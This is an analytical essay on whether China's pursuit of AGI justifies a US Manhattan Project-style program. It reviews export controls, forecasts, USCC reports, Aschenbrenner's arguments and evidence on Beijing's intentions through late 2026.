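# China's AGI ambitions and progress as a reason for a US national AGI project

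## Background: AGI, the leading labs and the two governments

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds human ability across essentially all cognitive work. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. Since 2024 a number of Americans have argued that their government should fund or direct a crash program to build it first, usually on the model of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Their most common argument is that China is racing toward AGI, is close enough to win, and would gain a lasting advantage if it did. Testing that argument requires examining Chinese plans, companies and chips, and defining a few technical terms that people use in different ways.

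### What counts as AGI

Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. AGI is a lower bar, but official documents often blur the two. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, called for a national AGI program. The report first defines AGI as matching humans in every cognitive domain, then adds that it would beat the sharpest human minds at every task, which is most of the way to superintelligence. A November 2026 press release from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) uses the term even more loosely, calling the chips in AI data centers "super intelligence" chips.

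*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, drawn from a standard theory of human cognition, and scores models with tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the scores are more useful for showing how uneven an AI system's abilities can be than for showing how capable today's best models are.

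The expected date of AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

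The definition of AGI can also change who seems closest to it. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills. On a definition like theirs, American labs are closest, because they hold the records on tests of reasoning and knowledge. If AGI must also do physical work, China may be closer than those scores suggest. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) notes that Chinese scientists see embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through robots, vehicles or drones, as a possible route to AGI. Such AI would need data from factories, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China can build up this data across its manufacturing base while depending less and less on the most advanced chips.

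### Models, chips and export controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the standard rises as models improve. The research group Epoch AI tracks the frontier with an index that combines many benchmarks. From August 2025 to June 2026, eight models in turn set a new high on that index. Six came from OpenAI, one from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic.

Compute is the processing power available for training and running models. Training, in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data, often uses the most compute, especially for frontier models. Both training and running models are done mostly on specialized chips. Nvidia designs many of the best ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the most advanced manufacturing depends on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

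That narrow supply chain gives Washington leverage over China, which it uses through export controls. These are US rules that restrict the sale or rental to China of advanced chips and the tools that make them. For years, the controls did not stop Chinese developers from renting American chips in data centers in third countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk that buyers will pass them on.

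A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Open source is a stricter term than open-weight, because it also covers the code and the training data. Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American labs mostly keep theirs closed. By the end of 2025, other developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to USCC. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy.

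Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is old and common. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its own premium image generator into smaller versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to query American models on a large scale and training on the answers. Distillation complicates comparisons of the two countries because it lets a lab skip much of the expensive training behind the original model. A Chinese model can therefore score close to an American one even if its makers could not have reached that level alone.

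### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, treats it as a spectrum, from things labs have done for years, such as having models write code, to models designing and training their successors with no human help. Rhodium judges that this last stage is not yet possible but may be near.

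Much of the urgency about China comes from the possibility that advanced AI might speed up AI research itself. Suppose two labs are progressing at the same pace, with one six months ahead. The leader's models then become good enough at research to triple its pace. Over the next six months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in eighteen months at the original pace, while the follower makes six months' worth. The lead has grown from six months' worth of progress to eighteen, measured at the original pace.

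By then, however, the follower has reached the point where the leader's acceleration began. If its pace of progress also triples, it is still only six months behind by the calendar. Faster progress makes the lead worth more while it lasts, but the lead becomes permanent only if something stops the follower from accelerating in the same way. A lack of compute could stop it, or the leader could use its months of great superiority to hold the follower back by economic, military or other means.

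This helps to explain why people who expect a decisive lead care so much about chips. Rhodium places Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls on technology exports in this group. They believe that the US has limited time to use its advantage in compute, and that China could gain the advantage if the US delays tightening controls. Rhodium contrasts them with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, and others who regard self-improvement as one more step in the normal course of AI development. This second group expects tighter controls to speed up China's efforts to do without American chips.

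METR (2025), an organization that tests what AI systems can do, ran a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. It found significant disagreement about whether automating AI research would transform the economy. Even a large lead in AGI might be hard to use. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and that it could sometimes fail to do so.

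### Who builds frontier AI

In the United States, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. In China, the leading developers include the technology giants Alibaba and ByteDance, younger companies such as Moonshot AI and Zhipu, and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. China also has state-backed research institutes, but companies make the best-known models in both countries.

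China's AI companies compete hard with one another. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls the domestic contest brutal and contrasts it with the common focus in Washington on Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which comes up in practically every congressional briefing. Two accounts agree that public money supports these companies but disagree on how far the state steers them. Stanford HAI describes a wide range of actors behind China's open-weight models and considers government support substantial but not the only cause of their success. The House Homeland Security Committee sees a deliberate national strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent.

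In China, the Politburo, a leadership group of the Communist Party, sets broad priorities, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issues the plans. American policymaking is more scattered. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) can only recommend policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, but it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule and directed its release. No single American office speaks for the country on AGI, and the same may be true of China.

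### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI now does a significant share of the work of improving AI. METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounts for around 80 percent of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, converts these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

The group changed its forecasts sharply because of that figure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather keep its automated researchers and lose all its human ones than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform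 top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would be AGI on almost any definition. They expect that China could probably steal the recipe for training such a system, and perhaps the weights, in which case an American lead might not last long.

This forecast calls for caution. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modeling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main result. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher anywhere from July 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November at under 4 percent. Their past record also suggests that they somewhat overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), described a rapid takeoff during 2027. In *Grading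 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. On one measure, however, AI's contribution, the new estimate puts reality five months ahead of the scenario.

A larger panel expects AGI much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for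 superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 percent chance of a date before 2039.

The requirements about price and commercial release explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, but surely not all of it. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training and the same data still disagree widely when they use the same definition. The panel seems to have underestimated progress on at least one near-term question. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours. METR measured a model at just over three hours on May 8, before the survey closed. This is evidence against the panel's distant dates but doesn't refute them, because software tasks are a narrow part of office work.

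How China bears on the case for a US project depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2027 or 2028, the chips and models that matter are those China has now or can get within a year or so, and an American crash program would barely have started. If it arrives around 2050, China has more than two decades to build up its own chip industry, and a lead of some months today is weak evidence about who will build AGI first.

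### Main events, 2017 to November 2026

- July 2017: China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.
- October 2022: The US imposed its first broad controls on exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- April 2023: The Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.
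- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that foresaw a US government AGI project.
- November 2024: The USCC recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.
- January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model.
- April 2025: The Politburo held a study session on AI.
- August 2025: The State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy for spreading AI through the economy.
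- November 2025: President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to science.
- March 2026: China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.
- November 2026: The US restricted the remote rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies. In the same week the USCC released USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), with a chapter on China's effort to control every layer of AI technology, and two House committee chairmen published their report on Chinese open-weight models.

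## The proposals for a US project and the argument from China

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* made the best-known case for a US project in June 2024, and the USCC presented a version of it to Congress that November. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which was also compared to the Manhattan Project but had a different purpose.

### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms roughly tripled what each unit of compute could achieve every year. Together these give roughly a tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute", or at least ten-thousandfold in four years. By his reckoning, the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had brought a gain of about that size and had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student.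 He thought it quite plausible that after another such jump, around 2027, models could do an AI researcher's job, and that many copies working at once could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Superintelligence would soon follow, bringing a military advantage that he compared to the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991.

Aschenbrenner predicted that the Communist Party would eventually recognize the importance of AGI and then make an extraordinary effort to compete, though he did not argue that Beijing had already begun a race. China could build its own chip clusters, since it makes its own AI chips and it adds power plants far faster than the United States does. It could also steal unpublished algorithms from American labs. Aschenbrenner estimated that one lab's algorithms would be worth as much to China as a tenfold larger cluster, and he thought the labs' security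 would hardly slow down a determined intelligence service.

From this he concluded that Washington would take charge by 2027 or 2028. It might do so without outright nationalization, through contracts like the Pentagon's with aircraft makers or through a joint venture with the labs and cloud companies. But the core researchers would move to a secure site and answer to a government chain of command. He argued that only a state could keep out another state's spies. He also wanted a lead of a year or two, because a lead of a month or two would leave no room to slow down if superintelligence proved dangerous. Much of this is forecast rather than proposal, since Aschenbrenner expected events to force the government to act whatever anyone recommended.

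### The commission's recommendation

In a proposal of less than half a page, the USCC asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The word "racing" implies a rival, but the recommendation does not name one. The USCC then made two specific requests.

First, the commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress usually provides money a year at a time, so an agency cannot easily promise a company that it will still be paying for a data center in year four. Multiyear authority would remove that obstacle. Private companies would do the work under contract, much as DuPont and others built and operated plants for the Army in the original Manhattan Project. The Army owned those plants and the bombs, but the commission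 did not specify who would own an AGI.

Second, the secretary of defense should give a "DX" rating to items in what the commission called the AI ecosystem. The Defense Priorities and Allocations System lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other business. Most rated orders carry a "DO" rating, which takes priority over any commercial order. The Pentagon reserves DX, which takes priority over DO, for a few programs of the highest national priority. If a manufacturer had promised its next hundred transformers to a commercial data center and the AGI project then placed a DX order, the project would get its transformers first. The rating only changes a customer's place in the queue and does not bring funding, although MeriTalk, a trade publication, described it as bringing top funding. It does not apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

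The commission named no budget and no deadline, and did not say which agency would run the program.

### The Genesis Mission

Trump's executive order of November 24, 2025 put the Department of Energy in charge of a computing platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers to the federal government's scientific data. The department is to use the platform to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them.

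The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, and it describes America as in a race for global technology dominance. It never mentions China or AGI. The Genesis Mission is therefore poor evidence that Washington has adopted the USCC's proposal or its reasons. The platform might help a later AGI program because it brings computers, data and researchers together, but the order does not set that as a goal.

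### The argument in six premises

Aschenbrenner and the commission rely on broadly the same argument, though neither set it out in this form:

1. AGI is reachable soon.
2. Whoever gets it first gains a large and lasting advantage.
3. Beijing is trying to get it. **(China)**
4. China could get there first or close behind. **(China)**
5. Private US labs would not hold the lead alone.
6. A government project would hold it at acceptable cost.

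The claims about Beijing's aims and China's abilities together form what can be called the China premise. China is also relevant to two of the other claims. How long an advantage lasts depends partly on what the loser can do about it, and Chinese spying was a major concern behind Aschenbrenner's doubt that private labs could hold the lead.

He argued for every step of the argument, while the USCC argued for very little of it in connection with AGI. Its technology chapter opens by claiming that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", which is a version of the second premise, but the chapter covers batteries and biotechnology as well as AI. It doesn't estimate when AGI might arrive or argue that a government program would do better than the labs.

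Some of the premises also weaken each other. If AGI arrives soon, a government program has little time to make a difference. The further behind China is, the more easily US labs can stay ahead without a program. The argument is strongest if AGI is a few years off and China is close enough to threaten a lead that the labs cannot protect on their own.

### The commission's evidence on China

Most of the chapter's evidence on AI concerns capability, and most of that evidence shows the United States ahead. The USCC found that the US led the world in AI models, total compute, cloud computing and advanced chips.

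The commission cited two estimates of how far Chinese companies' models were behind: at least a year, according to industry insiders in February 2024, and at least two years, according to Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, in April. By June some analysts thought that the best models from Baidu and Zhipu had reached GPT-4's level on certain measures. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so even this more favorable estimate implies a lag of about fifteen months. The commission also noted reports that Chinese companies were building largely on open models from the United States.

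The commission cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. A Huawei executive claimed that the company's Ascend 910B chip reached up to 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, in training language models. China had spent more than $150 billion of state money on its chip industry since 2014, and a state-backed fund had just raised another $47.5 billion. The commission still judged that China was unlikely to catch up on its own in making high-end AI chips at scale, at least with current technology.

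But some of the evidence suggested that China was catching up. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of the world's top 2 percent of AI researchers working in China rose from under 3 percent to 12 percent, while the share working in the US fell from 65 to 57 percent. Among the top 20 percent, China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. Chinese companies were also getting around the export controls by renting chips. iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that the US had blacklisted in 2019, was renting Nvidia A100s, and an Australian firm had set up a cloud service on newer Nvidia chips partly to serve Chinese customers. The commission cited Huawei as a warning against underestimating China. Critics had dismissed the company's replacement for Android, but five years later it was running on more than 900 million devices.

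This evidence supports the claim that China was one to two years behind in 2024 and had ways to narrow the gap, but not the claim that it might get to AGI first. The evidence about rented chips also supports the fifth premise, because it shows private companies selling a rival the means to catch up. But the obvious remedy is a rule against such rentals, and the United States adopted one in November 2026 without any AGI program.

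The chapter has much less on intent. The USCC described a "Sputnik moment" in May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo beat China's top Go player, followed by the State Council's AI plan that year and later the "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. It gave more detail on the armed forces. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to concern AI directly. Autonomous vehicles accounted for 38 percent of those, and command and control for only 4 percent. The commission warned that these figures were out of date, as they came from before ChatGPT. The evidence shows that the Chinese government wants AI for its economy and its weapons, but the commission did not discuss whether China also wants AGI.

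### Lovely's objection and the commission's best defense

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, did take a position on that, telling Reuters when the report came out that "China is racing towards AGI". This goes further than Aschenbrenner, who had predicted that China would race but had not said that it already was. By the time Helberg published *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), which argues that countries should not each build their own AI from scratch, he was the State Department's Under Secretary for Economic Affairs.

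Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, objected on the day of the report's release that it contained no evidence for Helberg's claim. He wrote that the report, which was nearly 800 pages long, mentioned AGI only in the sections that recommended racing to build it. He did not claim that China was definitely not racing, but he argued that a commissioner with solid evidence would presumably have put it in the report. He saw a parallel with the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

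The AI part of the chapter supports his claim. The USCC covered chips, compute, models, data, talent and military uses but never mentioned AGI. The text also contains the factual errors Lovely pointed out. It refers to a "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, calls OpenAI a model when it is a company, and says that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". These mistakes are embarrassing in a document that proposes a national AI program. They suggest that the commission worked carelessly, but they aren't evidence about what China is doing.

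A better defense of the commission than Helberg's remark is that its recommendation does not assert that China is racing, so it can serve as insurance in case China starts later. The chapter describes a government that wants to lead in AI and spends heavily on chips, and it recalls Project 596, the crash program that gave China the atomic bomb in 1964. Such a government could turn to AGI once AGI looked attainable, and the chips and engineers it had gathered for other purposes would be just as useful. A secret program might leave few traces in the open sources and expert testimony that the commission used. If an American program would need years to get going, waiting for proof of a Chinese one could mean starting too late.

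This is a respectable argument for preparing, but it works equally well whether or not China is racing, so those who make it abandon Helberg's claim. It also depends more on China's capability, and the commission's own evidence showed that China was a year or two behind and short of chips. That evidence supports guarding the lead, by tightening security at the labs and closing the rental loophole, at least as strongly as it supports building AGI faster.

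Lovely later made the stronger claim that the commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese race to AGI was itself fairly convincing evidence against one. That would follow if the commission had looked hard, but the chapter gives little sign that it did. The USCC skipped from the 2017 plan to the 2024 "AI+" initiative and left out the Politburo's April 2023 call for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which anyone arguing that China was racing to AGI would surely have wanted to quote. The chapter is therefore weak evidence either way about what Beijing wants.

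### The 2025 and 2026 reports

In its next annual report, the commission's most ambitious technology goal was for quantum computing. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) includes a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030, based on much the same reasoning as the AGI proposal, that the first country to get there could gain an irreversible advantage. Unlike the 2024 recommendation on AGI, this one explicitly states an assumption about China. For the purposes of the recommendation, the commission "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers that can break codes, and is probably hiding its most advanced work.

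The USCC's top priority in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft that would consolidate the enforcement of export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commission also wanted Washington to move from a "sell" model to a "rent" model for AI chips, so that Chinese customers could use chips above a certain performance level only through the cloud. Cloud providers would have to verify customers' identities and report suspicious activity, and the United States could in principle cut off access. The commission put one recommendation on advanced technology competition in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns AGI.

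By 2026 the USCC was paying more attention to the spread of Chinese AI. In March it described a feedback loop in which Chinese labs release cheap, open models, wide use helps the labs improve them, and better models attract more users. A country could gain a lot of influence this way without building AGI.

The annual report followed in November. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, counts 30 recommendations. The commission proposed independent security assessments and time-limited authorizations for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. It also wanted exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales would not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs. The summary mentions no AGI program.

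The 2026 evidence on Chinese intent is again largely military. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reports the commission's finding that China is trying to evade export controls to get chips for "intelligentised warfare", the Chinese military's term for using AI in weapons, command and logistics. That is a serious aim, but an army can pursue it with AI far less capable than AGI.

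The commission still found China well behind in compute, calling the gap "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips" (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*). If that is right, private companies and export controls preserved the American lead in compute for two years after the commission called for a Manhattan Project. This partly weakens the premise that the labs need a government project to stay ahead, but a lead in chips does not protect a lab's algorithms from theft.

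## What it would mean for China to be racing toward AGI

Helberg's remark that "China is racing towards AGI" could mean at least four things: that China wants to lead the world in AI, that people in China are trying to build AGI, that the central government is running a crash program to build it, or that China bases its pace on America's. These claims concern different people and call for different evidence.

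| Claim | Who would be doing it | Signs for | Signs against |
|---|---|---|---|
| China wants to lead the world in AI | Top leaders and ministries | Targets for world leadership; broad funding for chips, talent and applications | Leaders treat AI as a minor priority or settle for foreign systems |
| Chinese actors pursue AGI | Companies, institutes, local governments | Labs spend scarce compute on general models and on automating research | Labs give up frontier training to sell applications |
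| The central state runs a crash program | The Politburo and State Council, through a body with power over ministries and companies | A dedicated budget, pooled chips, reassigned researchers, secrecy | Scattered chips, money split among many fields, published weights |
| China sets its pace by the US | Leaders or companies | Deadlines and spending shift after American releases; regulators drop checks to save time | Regulators hold up Chinese models while American ones advance |

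Use of the word "AGI" in China is weak evidence that the country is racing toward it. Zilan Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai and a Chinese online community called Way to AGI, which claims 8 million members. The community's wiki recommends 129 foreign sources, only three of which focus explicitly on AGI. Much of the rest of the site teaches people to build simple chatbots and make money from them.

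Few people dispute that China wants to lead in AI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes the country as fighting a war for AI supremacy through widespread use and state control. A country could win that contest with the best factory robots and no AGI, so this is not enough to show that Beijing is pursuing AGI.

### Cases that test the definitions

DeepSeek is pursuing AGI without any known state direction. In early 2025 its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, provided all its funding, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Our destination is AGI." This shows that a Chinese company is pursuing AGI, but not that the state is. The distinction matters even if, as an American planner might argue, the Communist Party could take over any lab that got close. Until it does, the lab has only the chips and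 money it can get for itself, whereas a crash program could also give it those of other Chinese companies.

Other labs may be doing similar work without talking about AGI. Qian gives two examples in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026). The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its own work back into training and that discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said AI was generating 80 percent of its new code. Neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automating programming is useful whatever a company believes about AGI. The work is therefore better evidence of what a lab may soon be able to do than of what it wants.

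On its face, heavy government spending on AI for factories supports only the claim that China wants to lead. The spending is hard to classify because some of the scientists who receive it see embodied AI as a route to AGI, whereas Qian thinks the state is probably responding to a shrinking workforce. A lab can therefore do AGI research with a grant that a ministry awarded as industrial policy.

China's atomic bomb project is an example of a crash program. In January 1955, Mao Zedong and other leaders decided to build a bomb. They continued after the Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1959 and 1960, and in late 1962 a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai began to coordinate the ministries, factories and institutes involved. The program had a single goal, authority over other agencies, and a claim on scarce people and materials in a very poor country. Yet China was not trying to be first.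 Four countries already had the bomb when China tested its own in October 1964. A state can run a crash program without trying to be first. This distinction matters for AGI because the argument for a US national project is about who gets there first.

The United States is almost the reverse case. Its labs compete to build AGI and its government often talks about a race, but it has no federal crash program. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that Washington has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd for a country in a race. Any test of whether China is racing should also be applied to the United States. Neither country has a Manhattan Project, so by that test neither is racing. If labs like OpenAI and Anthropic are enough to show that the United States is racing, then DeepSeek has to count as evidence that China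 is too.

### The Believer and the Skeptic

In April 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate by an anonymous author between a Believer, who insists that China is racing to beat the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic, who doubts it. The essay defines "AGI-pilled" demandingly, as thinking that AI better than humans in essentially all cognitive domains is likely within years rather than decades, and that this justifies large-scale investment.

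The Believer points to the Politburo's 2023 call for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and to Liang's meetings with Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping after DeepSeek's success. The Skeptic answers that the phrase can mean general-purpose AI rather than AGI, and that the best seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. When the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology named AGI as a focus of a funding round, it put AGI in the same group as the metaverse, and the projects were to set up data centers with just 1,024 graphics chips each.

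They also disagree about China's spending. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of support for AI over five years. The Believer takes this as proof of commitment. The Skeptic points out that this is $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI and its partners, and that the Chinese money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. An earlier state "megaproject" for AI had spent only $300 million, on dozens of small projects.

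The most revealing exchange is about chips. American companies were then building clusters of 100,000 chips, and no Chinese company was. The Believer blames export controls and says that China would build such clusters if it could. The Skeptic replies that China added an estimated 1 million or more AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several such clusters, but spread them across small, often underused ones. The Skeptic is more convincing on whether China has a crash program, because a government that badly wanted AGI and was short of chips would have more reason to pool them. But the scattered chips are much weaker evidence about the labs' aims, since labs cannot take other organizations' chips.

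As evidence that China is not rushing, the Skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses this as diplomacy. Baidu's experience is stronger evidence. The company demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023, then had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license it for the public, while ChatGPT was already on the market. Officials trying to keep pace with America would probably have acted faster.

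ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic made the stronger case, especially about the government. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and it found no centralized push. Xi had spoken in general terms of mobilizing in the style of "two bombs, one satellite", the slogan for the Mao-era nuclear, missile and space programs, but had not applied this idea to AGI. The Believer's best point was that DeepSeek had brought new investment and official attention. ChinaTalk said it would reconsider if the government or major investors began to centralize resources radically while changing their tone in public.

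The verdict on the government seems right for early 2025, but the one on the companies is less well supported. The essay says it is strictly about intent, yet it counts the huge funding gap between Chinese and American labs in the Skeptic's favor. A lab with a tenth of OpenAI's money may want AGI just as much. The gap shows that China's investors and large technology companies had not made a comparable bet, but it doesn't show whether Liang wants AGI.

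Six months later the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* took the opposite view of the state's role. It describes AGI as a top Party priority, within a "single, state-directed project" that combines frontier research with wide use. Some of its best evidence comes from local government. The city of Beijing and the science ministry backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 the city adopted measures to pool compute and explore new paths to AGI. Anhui province co-hosted a contest that drew more than 300 teams, with subsidies for winners who set up there. These examples are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state support something they call AGI. But contests and provincial subsidies look much more like China's usual industrial policy than the bomb program.

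### Signs from 2026

By May 2026 the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralize compute, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The evidence on secrecy is less settled. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that leaders of Chinese labs reported no official pressure to stop publishing their models' weights, though other reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced models. A government that saw these models as first steps toward a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let companies give them away. Open weights don't rule out a secret program elsewhere, but such a program would have to do without many of the country's best-known labs or hide their involvement.

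Limits on researchers' movement are the strongest new sign of state control. In May, Bloomberg reported that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. By late September, it reported, the requirement extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short holidays. The Taiwanese journalist 吳 relays both reports in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026). On September 15, China also imposed exit bans on people it deems a danger to "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

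*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cited earlier warnings to Chinese AI leaders against visiting the United States as a sign of growing government interest. The new rules resemble China's long-standing limits on travel by nuclear scientists, but China also restricts travel by executives of state-owned companies, and the new rules cover chipmakers as well as AI labs. Their official aim is to stop technology from leaking abroad, which a government would want whether it valued AI as a path to AGI, for weapons or for exports. It would be stronger evidence of a crash program if the state moved researchers from rival companies into a common project.

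Some Chinese companies measure themselves against American labs. In June 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), told Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's Mythos model before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. An essay in The Wire China argues that recent models from Zhipu and Moonshot surprised people who had wrongly taken Beijing's focus on economic uses to mean that Chinese labs weren't aiming for the frontier. This is evidence that Chinese companies pursue advanced AI and track American progress, but it isn't much evidence about the Politburo's intentions.

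### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, argues that the race is largely a story told by Americans who gain from it. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) examined the dangers of race rhetoric and of a real race. His later paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, disputes the specific claim that China is competing to reach superintelligence first and turn it into lasting dominance. He concludes that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

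He and the researcher Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, that its top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that there is no sign of a Manhattan Project-style investment. They write that the real race to AGI is among American companies.

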